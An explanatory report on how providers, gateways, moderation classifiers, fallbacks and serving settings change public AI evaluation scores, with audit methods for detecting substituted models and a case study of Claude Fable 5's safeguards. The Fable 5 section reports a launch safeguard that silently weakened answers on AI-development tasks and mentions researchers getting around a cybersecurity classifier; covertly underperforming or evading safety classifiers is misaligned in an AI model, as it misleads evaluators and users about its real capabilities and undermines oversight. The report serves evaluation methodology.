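# Access conditions in public AI evaluations: how provider, region, account, credits and moderation affect scores

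## What a score measures when a model is reached through a service

In an AI evaluation, a tester gives a model a set of tasks and marks the answers according to a rule. The result is usually one figure, such as the share of questions the model got right. Evaluators mostly reach the model over the internet through a company that runs it, and any of that company's account rules, filters and settings can change the score even if the model stays the same. Readers still tend to take the score as a fact about the model.

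A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds. A model has open weights if its developer lets the public download them, which is how the NTIA, a US government agency, defines open models. It has closed weights if the developer keeps them and sells only the use of the model. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another and receives replies. An evaluation harness is the software that sends the test questions, collects the replies and computes the score. The provider is the organisation whose computers run the model for the evaluator. It may not be the developer, and the OECD also separates the firms that train a model from the providers that offer it. An endpoint is the address and configuration to which the harness sends its requests.

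Access conditions are all the details of how an evaluator reached a model: the provider, endpoint, interface, region, account, date, and credit source (who paid for the requests and on what terms). Evaluators seldom report all of them when they publish scores. An access effect is a difference in results caused by changing these conditions while the requested model and the test stay the same.

### The path of one question

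Suppose a test includes a virology question about which receptor on human cells a certain virus binds to. It has four options, and C is correct. The harness puts the question into a template with instructions for formatting the answer. It adds settings such as the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, and a limit on the reply's length in tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. Evaluators choose the template and settings, and their choices differ. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, compared four public implementations of one science test and found default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. The format of the request can also affect the score. Epoch AI cites the developer Minimax, which reports a gap of 23 percentage points between its own API format and the generic one on tau-bench, a test in which the model deals with a simulated user.

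OpenAI then checks the account and rejects the request if the key has been revoked, the request comes from an unsupported country, or the account has exceeded its credits or its rate limit, the amount of traffic it may send in a given time. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, access to its specialised security models, and their behaviour, depend on which organisation and project OpenAI has approved. That approval can also determine which version a model's short name refers to, so two evaluators could use the same name and reach different models. If an account sends many requests that OpenAI's systems rate as risky, OpenAI may run additional safety checks on every later request from that account to certain GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. A hacking test might therefore delay answers on a later virology test run from the same account, perhaps long enough for the harness to time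 out.

Some evaluators send their requests to a gateway, such as OpenRouter, which passes them on to one of several providers. By default, OpenRouter picks a provider at random for each request, favouring those that do better on price, speed, reliability and other factors. Neighbouring questions in one test can therefore go to different companies. If a request fails, OpenRouter tries another provider. A provider that does not support one of the evaluator's settings may ignore that setting. Epoch AI ran into a related fault when Amazon's service did not receive the right reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, and an open-weight model performed the same at all three effort levels, although it should have reasoned more at the higher ones.

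Location can affect a score in two ways. A provider may accept or reject a request depending on the request origin, the place it appears to come from. The processing region, where the provider runs the model, can determine which endpoint receives the question and which checks apply to it. For example, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists a check for answers unsupported by the user's source documents as available in only four of the company's cloud regions.

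Before the virology question reaches the model, it may have to pass a moderation layer, a filter or classifier outside the model that inspects requests or answers and can stop or redirect them. Microsoft runs every prompt through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and returns an error if the prompt reaches a filtered level of severity. Defaults differ between companies. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but protections against a few core harms, such as danger to children, always apply. Filtering can also vary over time under the same settings. If Microsoft's filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered and the response notes this, so a prompt that was blocked one day can go through the next.

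A classifier can also change which model answers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that automated monitors sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity. The model that produces the answer (the served model) then differs from the one requested. Users of Anthropic's API can ask for a substitute in advance. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the service then retries a declined request on another Claude model and names that model in the response. The biology classifier can react to beneficial life-science work, so an innocent question about viral receptors could plausibly trigger this switch. Later turns of the same conversation may then go straight to the substitute for about an hour, so one flagged message in a multi-turn test can change which model answers the rest.

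Even after a test question reaches the model's weights, the provider's choices can affect the answer. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists several reasons why endpoints for the same model behave differently, including default sampling settings, limits on input and output length, and the software that parses prompts. Another is quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and computing. This is a borderline case of serving the same model, because the weights themselves are rounded, but providers sell the rounded copy under the same name. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of governments that work on AI measurement, warns that providers may serve one underlying model "with materially different capabilities". Some providers also add a system prompt, a standing instruction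 placed ahead of the user's text. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that tests of written answers can wrongly suggest that an honest provider using such a prompt has swapped the model for another.

Besides these choices, faults and chance also affect scores. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced several weeks of intermittently worse answers from Claude in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. Even without a bug, two identical requests can get different replies. NAAIMES notes that answers vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. An evaluator who sees two scores differ therefore needs to repeat the test under the same access conditions to learn how much of the gap is ordinary variation.

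The answer may have to pass a second filter before it reaches the evaluator. On Microsoft's service, if the harness requests the whole reply at once, a filtered reply normally comes back empty. If the harness receives the reply in pieces as the model writes it, text arrives until the filter intervenes, and the evaluator may be left with part of an explanation and no answer letter.

Last, the harness has to find the answer in the reply. For multiple-choice tests, it typically searches for a fixed pattern, such as the word "Answer" followed by a letter. If a reply names the right receptor but stops before the letter C, it doesn't match the pattern, and a simple harness marks the question wrong. Providers can cause this even without a filter. Epoch AI found several that returned empty or shortened replies, in some cases because their real length limit was lower than the one they advertised.

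### Four outcomes that a log can merge

Along this path the virology question can go astray in four ways, and a careless log records them all as the same thing.

A refusal is a response in which the model itself declines to answer. For example, the model receives a question about how viruses infect people and replies that it cannot help with such requests.

A block is a request or answer stopped by a moderation layer. For example, a biology classifier reacts to the words "virus" and "bind", and the evaluator gets a notice instead of an answer. The model may never have received the question, or it may have written a good reply that the filter withheld. Google's *Safety and content filters* also distinguishes the filter from the model, stating that filters form a barrier against harmful output but "don't directly influence the model's behavior".

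A fallback is an answer from a different model to a redirected request. The classifier reacts as before, but the question goes to an older model, which answers C. The harness marks the answer correct and credits it to the newer model.

An access failure is a missing or cut-off answer caused by a rate limit, timeout, token limit or server error. For example, a harness may send questions so fast that the provider rejects one regardless of its content, leaving the answer field empty.

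Logs merge these outcomes partly because companies signal them differently. Web services attach a status code to every response, with 200 for success and codes in the 400s and 500s for errors. Google returns error 400 when it blocks a prompt or an answer. Microsoft also returns error 400 for a blocked prompt, but for a blocked answer it returns code 200 and a field that gives the content filter as the reason for stopping. Anthropic returns code 200 for a block, so a harness that checks only for errors will miss all of Anthropic's blocks. A harness that discards all errors as technical failures will discard Google's blocks with them, and its score will then cover only the questions that the filter let through.

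The term "refusal" can also mislead evaluators. Anthropic's API uses it to label a classifier's intervention, which is a block under the definitions above. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text without that label. But Anthropic's billing guide for Claude Fable 5 applies the label to both, and refers readers to a category field that names the classifier responsible. That field cannot always distinguish the two, because it stays empty for a block that fits none of the named categories. An evaluator who counts only labeled responses may therefore miss refusals, and treating every label as the model's own decision will overstate how often the model declines. NAAIMES recommends reading transcripts, especially of failed or odd items, and running automated searches for refusal phrases when there are too many transcripts to read.

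### The model or the service

How much access conditions matter depends on what the evaluation is for. Two evaluators can draw different conclusions from the same log if one wants to know what a model can do, for example to judge whether it could help someone build a weapon, and the other wants to know what a user gets from a particular service, for example before a hospital buys it.

Take an invented test of 100 questions, sent to one model through one provider:

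| What happened | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The requested model answered | 80 | 72 |
| Refusal | 4 | 0 |
| Block | 6 | 0 |
| Fallback | 6 | 3 |
| Access failure | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

The relevant score for the hospital is 75%, as long as the test used the kind of account and settings the hospital would have. It does not matter to a doctor which model wrote a correct reply or why a reply never came.

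For an evaluator who asks about the model, the 75% score is wrong because it credits the model with three answers that another model gave, and counts against it ten questions on which a filter or a technical fault withheld the answer. The model answered 80 questions and got 90% of them right. The evaluator cannot extend that figure to the whole test, because filters do not stop questions at random, and the ones they stop may be harder or easier than the rest. The model's score on the whole test could have been anywhere from 72%, if it had failed all 20 remaining questions, to 92%, if it had got them all right, and the evaluator cannot narrow that range from the log alone. The four refusals are hard to score even for this evaluator. They are real behaviour and belong in a study of how the model behaves, but a model that declines to name a receptor may still be able to name it.

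Epoch AI addresses both questions in its work. When it compared providers, it retried each failed request up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer, because it wanted to measure provider reliability as well. It normally clears errors before publishing model scores on its benchmarking site. NAAIMES asks evaluators to decide their purpose before they start, and to record whether the model's safeguards were on or off and why. That purpose then determines how to score each of the four outcomes.

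A service can change without any change to the model behind it. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant, including one to how much reasoning the model did. Users complained for six weeks that quality had dropped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the changes affected neither the API nor the model's weights. An evaluator who tested Claude Code in those weeks could have measured a real decline that would not be expected in tests of the same model through the API.

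Evaluators can more easily measure a model apart from any service when its weights are open. Artificial Analysis runs its own copy of each open model it covers, at the highest recommended precision, and reports the accuracy of commercial endpoints as a percentage of that copy's accuracy. This baseline still has serving settings, but the evaluator chose them and can publish them. An outside evaluator cannot run its own copy of a closed model, so the natural reference is the developer's API, which comes with the developer's account rules and filters.

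## Recording the provider and endpoint, and checking what they serve

An evaluator can tie a score to one provider only if every question went to that provider and the log shows it. By default, a gateway picks a provider for each request, so questions in the same test may go to different providers. The evaluator therefore has to specify the provider before the test, and then check that the endpoint's behavior matches its label.

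### Fixing the route and keeping a log

OpenRouter lets a client list the providers it will accept, in order, with `provider.order` and forbid all others with `allow_fallbacks: false`. A "fallback" here is another provider of the same model, not a different model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, used these settings to send the same prompts to several companies that host one open-weight model. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, likewise fixed one provider for each of 16 models and switched off rerouting. With only one provider listed, a failed request returns an error instead of an answer from a company outside the test.

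The request should also name a dated version of the model, if the provider offers one. A model name can refer to the exact released weights, to a variant such as a "thinking" or dated release, or to a whole family. Li, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that many catalogues and dashboards don't distinguish between these. Only the exact weights identify what produced a score. Artificial Analysis records the exact weights for its own copies of open models where it can. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it publishes the revision code of the weights it downloaded. For a closed model, the nearest equivalent is the developer's dated name, but the evaluator has to trust that it still refers to the same weights.

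Responses usually include the name of the model that produced them. The harness should save that name for every question, because a few substituted answers will not show up in a summary of the run. A dishonest gateway can still report a false name. Some responses also include a `system_fingerprint`, a code that typically changes when the model behind an endpoint changes, and the number of cached tokens, the part of a prompt that the provider had already processed for an earlier request. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tracks both through long conversations, since a switch to another model resets the cache and the count drops.

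For each setting, the evaluator needs to know what the harness requested and what the endpoint did. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) checked this for temperature on 36 endpoints serving two open models. They sent 20 prompts at temperature 0 and again at temperature 1, and compared the first 16 tokens of the replies. Six endpoints appeared to ignore the setting. A similar check works for reasoning effort. If a model writes as much at the low level as at the high one, the setting probably never reached it.

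The harness should save the token limit it requested, the limit the provider advertises, the length of each reply and the stated reason for stopping. If many replies stop at the same length, well short of the requested limit, the provider probably has a lower limit that it does not disclose. The harness should also record the date, because endpoints change, and the interface, because a chat website may answer differently from the API.

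### Epoch AI's comparison of providers

Epoch AI measured how much the choice of provider matters by running five open models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and varying only the provider. The models were gpt-oss-120b (at three levels of reasoning effort), GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. Epoch AI averaged four runs for each combination, rather than the usual 8 to 32, because more runs would have cost too much even with credits that OpenRouter donated.

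Scores differed between providers for all five models, though the size of the difference varied by model. Providers did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, then a new release, than with the established Qwen3. Epoch AI concluded that the provider affects results more than any other part of accessing a model. However, two providers whose scores differ by a few points may be serving the model equally well. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss-120b, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant. Repeated runs of an identical set-up varied about as much.

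Many of the larger losses came from access failures that three retries did not clear. The causes call for different remedies:

| Cause | What Epoch AI saw | What a further retry would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Mainly six providers, especially with GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter | Usually succeed if the harness slows down |
| Empty or shortened reply | Three providers, with the token limit not yet reached | Perhaps succeed, unless the fault is permanent |
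| Undisclosed token limit | Three providers cut replies off below the limit they advertised | Fail again on questions that need long answers |
| Advertised limit too low for the test | Epoch AI dropped the provider for that model | Fail again on the same questions |
| Timeout | A few replies ran past ten minutes | Favour shorter attempts |
| Endless repetition | Rarely, a model repeated part of its reply until it reached the limit | Give the model a second chance at the question |

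Errors can come from the gateway rather than the provider. When Epoch AI reached the provider Fireworks through the OpenRouter gateway, it got rate-limit errors and shortened replies, which OpenRouter may have caused. An evaluator can check by sending the same questions to the provider directly.

Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right whenever it answers, and a busy provider rejects a tenth of the questions at random. If those errors count as wrong answers, as in this experiment, the score falls to 72%, which reflects what a customer of that provider would get. In a comparison of models, however, a model should not lose eight points because its provider had too little capacity. This is why Epoch AI clears errors from its published model scores, except in what it calls pathological cases.

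Resending failed questions gives a fair score only if the failures are unrelated to the questions. Rate-limit errors are mostly unrelated, but timeouts and token limits affect the longest answers, which models tend to write on the hardest questions. If the harness resends such a question until a reply fits, it keeps the short attempts and discards the long ones, which may be better or worse. The evaluator should raise the limit or change the provider instead. Epoch AI dropped Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras because gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer on this test, and those providers allowed fewer.

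A harness also has to detect an error before it can retry. Li and colleagues examined commercial endpoints for open-weight models in the last three months of 2025, and found failures that returned the success code, 200. Some had an empty body and others had an error message inside an apparently normal reply. Some providers also returned code 400, which indicates a fault in the client's request, for faults on their own servers. A harness that relies only on the codes would mark an empty reply as a wrong answer from the model, so the log needs the full response as well as the code.

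In the same study, Li and colleagues found that providers' listed prices mostly stayed close to the developer's own, while speed, context length (how much text the model can take in at once) and reliability varied much more. Some providers were slow on fewer than 0.3% of calls and others on nearly 5%, but the threshold for counting a call as slow was not published. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which supplied the data, and they declare this as a potential conflict of interest. It matters most for their estimate that routing requests among providers cut the cost of one model by 37.8% and raised the speed of another by about 90%, because AI Ping does this kind of routing itself. The findings on error codes are less likely to be biased, and an evaluator can check them by sending a few deliberately faulty requests. Li and colleagues did not test whether different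 providers' answers were equally good.

### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis does test this with its Endpoint Accuracy Index, which covers open models that many companies serve.

First, Artificial Analysis downloads the official weights and sets up its own reference copy with the settings that the model's developer and the makers of the serving software recommend. It publishes the details, which for gpt-oss-120b include eight Nvidia B200 chips, the exact version of the serving software, and weights in a 4-bit format. This is the model's native format, so low precision does not always mean that a provider has compressed a model.

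Next, it gives the endpoint and the reference the same three tests:

- 500 tasks in which the model has to call software tools correctly, run three times
- 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, run ten times
- 25 questions on collections of documents about 100,000 tokens long, run 25 times

It uses the same sampling settings throughout, sets reasoning to the highest level, and allows the longest input and output that the endpoint supports. A provider with a low token limit therefore loses points, whereas Epoch AI would have excluded that provider.

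Artificial Analysis then divides the endpoint's average accuracy on each test by the reference's, and averages the three ratios. If the endpoint's accuracies are *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ and the reference's are *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, the index is

100 × (*a*₁/*r*₁ + *a*₂/*r*₂ + *a*₃/*r*₃) / 3.

A value of 100 means that the endpoint matches the reference. The three tests count equally, so the index can be high even when one result is poor. When the index launched on August 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that some endpoints for gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool use, against 37% for the reference, a ratio of 59%. An endpoint with that ratio would still get an index of 86 if it matched the reference on the other two tests. An evaluator who plans to test tool use should look at the separate ratios.

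Finally, Artificial Analysis estimates how much of the gap could be due to chance. Repeated runs of a test give slightly different scores, and their spread shows how precisely the average is known. Artificial Analysis uses the spread in both the endpoint's and the reference's results to calculate a 95% confidence interval around the index. The endpoint counts as matching if the interval includes 100, and as significantly worse if the whole interval is below 100. A match can also mean that the results were too noisy to show a difference, and about one in 20 perfectly faithful endpoints would have an interval that excludes 100 by chance.

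The launch results for gpt-oss-120b point to causes other than compressed weights. Providers parsed and formatted tool calls differently. Some endpoints produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same requested reasoning level, and some cut off the long documents. How much endpoints differed depended heavily on the model. For GLM-5.2, the endpoints with the strictest output limits scored half the reference score or less on the hard academic questions, while most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. These figures are from August. Artificial Analysis has since corrected two answer keys in the long-document test and raised its repeats from 10 to 25, so later index values are not strictly comparable with these.

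The index is a better guide to accuracy than to reliability, because if Artificial Analysis runs a test on an endpoint more than once on the same day, it uses the run with the fewest errors.

### Detecting a substitute from its text

A low index can mean either that the provider served the right model badly or that it served a different one. A provider could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one, and no single reply would look suspicious. Researchers have developed statistical audits of the returned text to check for such substitution.

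A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so anyone with the advertised model's weights can calculate how likely it was to have written each token in a reply. A token's surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 6.9 for one in a thousand. If the provider serves a different model, its replies will sometimes contain tokens that the advertised model would very rarely have chosen, which raises the total surprisal.

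Honest providers' replies can also contain more unlikely words, because of a higher temperature, a repetition penalty or a hidden system prompt. An audit that compares an endpoint with one standard set-up will therefore wrongly flag providers that chose other settings. Mei and colleagues rely on the observation that such settings shift all the replies together, while occasional substitution makes a few replies very odd and leaves most normal.

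Their audit sends 200 ordinary prompts and scores each reply under the advertised model. The score is

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*²,

where the sums run over the tokens in the reply, *s* is a token's surprisal, *H* is the surprisal the model would produce on average at that point, and *σ*² is the variance of that surprisal. A reply that the model really wrote should score near zero, and one above 3 is very unusual. The auditor does not know the provider's temperature, so the audit recalculates the scores for every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01. It keeps the one at which the scores sum most nearly to zero. This removes the shift that all the replies share.

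The audit then counts the replies that still score above 3. To set a threshold for this count, Mei and colleagues ran the model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, penalties, system prompts and precisions. For each configuration, they found the count that the model's replies exceeded at most 5% of the time, and they used the highest of these counts as the threshold. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the threshold was 7 out of 200.

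Mei and colleagues tried the audit on 26 commercial endpoints that they took to be honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Google's Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%. They judged honesty from the providers' own descriptions and the temperature check, so the group could have included a provider that lied convincingly.

To measure detection, they built mixtures in which another model wrote about 10% of the replies. The substitute's replies came from commercial endpoints, and the rest came from the researchers' own copy of the advertised model. The detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests, show how much depends on the substitute:

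| Model that replaced Qwen3.8-27B | Replies up to 30 tokens | Replies up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from another company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |

Across both advertised models, the audit detected at least 69% of the mixtures in 13 of 16 settings. It was less reliable with Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same model. When the developer's own platform supplied long replies from that release, the audit almost never detected them, even if they made up a quarter of the total. An evaluator would particularly want to catch this substitution, because an endpoint still serving the previous version can easily be mistaken for the new one. More requests help in other cases. For the copy from another company, using 400 requests raised detection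 on long replies from 69% to 93%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip.

Passing the audit does not show that an endpoint is suitable for an evaluation. The method is designed to ignore differences in temperature and penalties, although these can change a benchmark score. It also mostly misses compression, flagging endpoints with 4-bit weights in at most 1.3% of audits on short replies. It did flag an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt, in 79% of audits on short replies and 99% on long ones. The evaluator therefore still needs the settings log and a direct comparison of accuracy.

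Zhang and colleagues use a more sensitive signal in their method, IRIS. They ask an endpoint many times for random output, such as 16 symbols chosen from 0 and 1. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each tends to produce certain patterns, such as a particular opening sequence. A classifier can learn these patterns from a trusted endpoint's replies, without access to the weights. When the researchers fixed the provider on OpenRouter and compared companies serving the same open model, they could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of companies.

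Providers often compress the weights by different amounts, but a difference between their endpoints doesn't show that numerical precision is the cause. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues perfectly separated an endpoint that served Qwen3-235B at 16-bit precision from one that served it at 8-bit precision. Different companies ran the two endpoints, so their hardware, software and default settings may have differed as well, and the researchers describe provider and precision as "perfectly confounded". They also found that, of three companies advertising 8-bit precision for Mistral Nemo, one was perfectly distinguishable from the other two.

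To isolate the effect of precision, an evaluator has to run the same weights at two precisions on the same machine with the same software. Zhang and colleagues did this with small Qwen3 models and found that precision alone can detectably change a model's replies. The share of replies that showed the model was a 4-bit copy rose from 35% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 100% for one with 4 billion. A difference in random digits need not mean a difference in exam scores, which an evaluator can check only by running the exam.

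### Closed models and unknown gateways

These audits lose much of their power when the developer keeps the weights private. API-TAIL cannot calculate *z* without them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) limits its method to open models because the auditor needs a copy to run. The auditor generates many replies to each prompt on that copy, scores them, and finds where the provider's reply ranks among them. If the two models are the same, the provider's replies should be spread evenly over the ranks.

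For a closed model, the auditor cannot run their own copy, so they use the developer's API as the reference. Fang and colleagues use it to collect questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of the model's knowledge. A model often gives the same answer to such a question every time, even if it is wrong, while other models give different answers. The auditor first measures how often the reference's answers differ from its earlier ones, then flags any other endpoint whose answers differ from the reference's significantly more often. The method detected all 155 complete substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price tier, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a reference with itself.

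It found partial substitution harder to detect. Even with two rounds of questions, it reached a 95% detection rate only once the substitute handled 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models. API-TAIL often did as well at 10%, but the comparison is rough because the two teams tested different models. A more basic limitation, which Fang and colleagues note, is that they fingerprint an endpoint and not the weights behind it. The reference includes the developer's hidden prompts and filters, so if the developer changes them, an honest reseller with an older set-up may start to look dishonest. The audit also cannot check the developer, because it assumes that the developer's endpoint is genuine.

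Published error rates for these methods also depend on who does the testing. Zhang and colleagues report that IRIS wrongly flagged honest endpoints 1.7% of the time on average, but when Fang and colleagues ran the released IRIS code in their own set-up, it raised false alarms in 4 of 16 cases. Zhu and colleagues report that their test beat two earlier ones in every setting they tried, but after Mei and colleagues adapted it to allow for many legitimate configurations, it detected none of their 10% mixtures. Before relying on an audit, an evaluator should run it on an endpoint known to be honest, with the same prompts and settings as the planned test.

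Two 2026 studies examined what resellers and gateways were serving. Fang and colleagues audited 28 endpoints on six anonymous platforms and found seven inconsistent with their references, two of them close to the threshold. Six of the seven claimed to be Claude models. In the worst case, the answers from an endpoint for Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the reference's on 48% of questions, while the reference's own answers differed from each other on 4%. Because such results do not show what caused the mismatch, Fang and colleagues treat them as grounds for investigation.

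Lin and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 24 models from replies sent by the developers' own APIs, using features such as the number of reasoning steps and whether the final answer was right. They then tested ten commercial gateways, also anonymous, with 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography. The classifier for GPT-5 recognised 97% of replies from OpenAI. Of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it recognised at least 89% of replies from five, and between 13% and 71% from the other four. A gateway with a low share may have substituted another model, but adding instructions or reducing the reasoning effort could also change the features that the classifier uses.

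The study's second test was a 25-turn conversation in which the user stated a preference, later changed it, and finally asked the model to recall it. Through OpenAI's API, GPT-4o passed every check in all five attempts. Through one gateway, it passed the check at turn 24 in only one of five attempts. The gateway's responses showed four system fingerprints, compared with one from OpenAI, and only 4% of input tokens came from the cache, compared with 49% through OpenAI. The gateway may have switched models or silently dropped the start of the conversation, but the study could not tell which. Either would invalidate the results of an evaluation with long tasks.

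The companies are anonymous in both studies, so an evaluator cannot look up a particular gateway. Before paying for the full test, the evaluator can instead send a sample of the planned questions, several times each, through both the gateway and the developer's API, and compare the scores, reply lengths and errors.

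## Scoring refusals, blocks and answers from a substitute model

Even on the developer's own API, some test questions never reach the requested model, and others are answered by a different model. The evaluator has to decide how to score these questions. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, that decision changed the score on one science exam by almost 38 percentage points.

### The Claude Fable 5 safeguards

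On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, with some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of large AI models, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), what happens to a flagged request depends on the interface. The Claude apps automatically send it to another model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and notify the user. The API blocks the request and gives a reason, unless the developer has opted in to a fallback. An evaluator who pasted a virology question into the app could therefore get an answer from Opus, while one who sent it through the API with default settings could get no answer.

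The classifiers are designed to block many requests that are probably benign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin", which was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a science exam is likely to contain far more biology than ordinary traffic.

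One launch safeguard weakened Fable 5's answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as the infrastructure for training large models, without telling the user or leaving any sign in the response. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers protested, and the day after the launch the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Under the revised system card, these requests fall back to an Opus model, like other flagged requests. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on AI engineering before the change may have recorded deliberately weakened answers as the model's best work. The share of weakened answers could have been far above 0.03% on a benchmark made up of such tasks.

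On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier, because Amazon researchers had found a way around the old one. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

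Mercor, which publishes the APEX benchmarks, tested Fable 5 before and after the suspension. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on its software engineering test fell by roughly 10 points, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from the half in which the model diagnoses faults from the kind of data that running systems produce. The score on that half fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the score on the software integration half fell by only two points. On a separate test of professional office work, Fable 5 solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 before the suspension. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier. This is an inference, since Mercor gives no count of fallbacks, but the losses are in the kind of work that Anthropic had warned about.

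Anthropic then loosened its biology safeguards, announcing a narrower classifier in August that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). By then, flagged biology questions went to Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed attempts to extract the model's reasoning among the requests that may fall back, but according to the page that replaced it, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, these attempts now get no answer from any model. A score for "Claude Fable 5" from June may therefore differ from one from September even if the weights are identical.

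### Telling the outcomes apart in a log

On Anthropic's API, four fields separate most of the outcomes:

| Outcome | Status code | Stop reason | Model named | Answer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 200 | Usually a normal end | Requested model | The model declines in words |
| Block | 200 | `refusal` | Requested model | Empty or cut off |
| Fallback | 200 | Normal end | Substitute | An answer |
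| Access failure: rate limit or server error | 400s or 500s | None | None | None |
| Access failure: token limit | 200 | Token limit reached | Requested model | Cut off |

If an evaluator sends the questions as a batch job, Anthropic lists blocked items as "succeeded". A harness can also hide blocks. Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records a block under the stop reason `content_filter` and by default passes the item on for scoring. The item typically scores zero, and UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that this is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Evaluators can set Inspect to raise an error instead, but they also have to set it to continue after errors, or the first block will end the run. The error setting can apply to a model that marks the answers as well as to the model under test. If a classifier blocks the marking model, a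 good answer may go unmarked.

A harness can usually detect a fallback from the model named in the response, but not when it streams the reply. The opening message names the requested model, even if a classifier intervenes later and a substitute continues from the partial text. A marker in the reply shows where the substitute took over. Later turns that go straight to the substitute have no marker, because no model declined them. The most complete record is `usage.iterations`, which lists every attempt and the model that made it.

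An access failure can also look like a block. If the substitute model has reached its own rate limit, Anthropic skips the fallback and returns the original block, so a harness that sends questions too fast can lower its score without logging an error. The response may then recommend a model to try directly, which is the main clue that a fallback should have happened.

UK AISI supports automatic fallback in Inspect only on Anthropic's own API. On the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, Inspect ignores the setting and shows a warning. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes the same kind of block on Amazon's service and warns customers that block rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models. The same Inspect command could therefore produce a mixture of Fable and Opus answers on Anthropic's API and a series of zeros on Amazon's service.

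The category field can show that the harness's own instructions caused a block. Many test templates include instructions for the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, for example in a scratchpad section or a separate output field. Anthropic lists both as common triggers of the category `reasoning_extraction`, which has no recommended substitute model. Such a template could produce scores of zero even on questions about history or tax law. The remedy is to reword the template, because resending the same request will usually fail again.

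Material that the evaluator did not write can also trigger a block, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that on several of its benchmarks, most of Fable 5.1's blocks came after the model had started work. In the median case, the model had already produced about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. In 40% of cases, it had opened a data file in a format common in single-cell biology. The log of a task blocked partway contains the requested model's work up to the block, followed by either nothing or another model's continuation.

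An evaluator could not have detected the silent weakening at launch from any field in the log. The status code, stop reason and model name matched those of a normal answer, and the reply was plausible but worse. The only ways to discover the weakening were to read the system card or to compare results with a copy of the model that lacked the safeguard.

### Three scores from one set of answers

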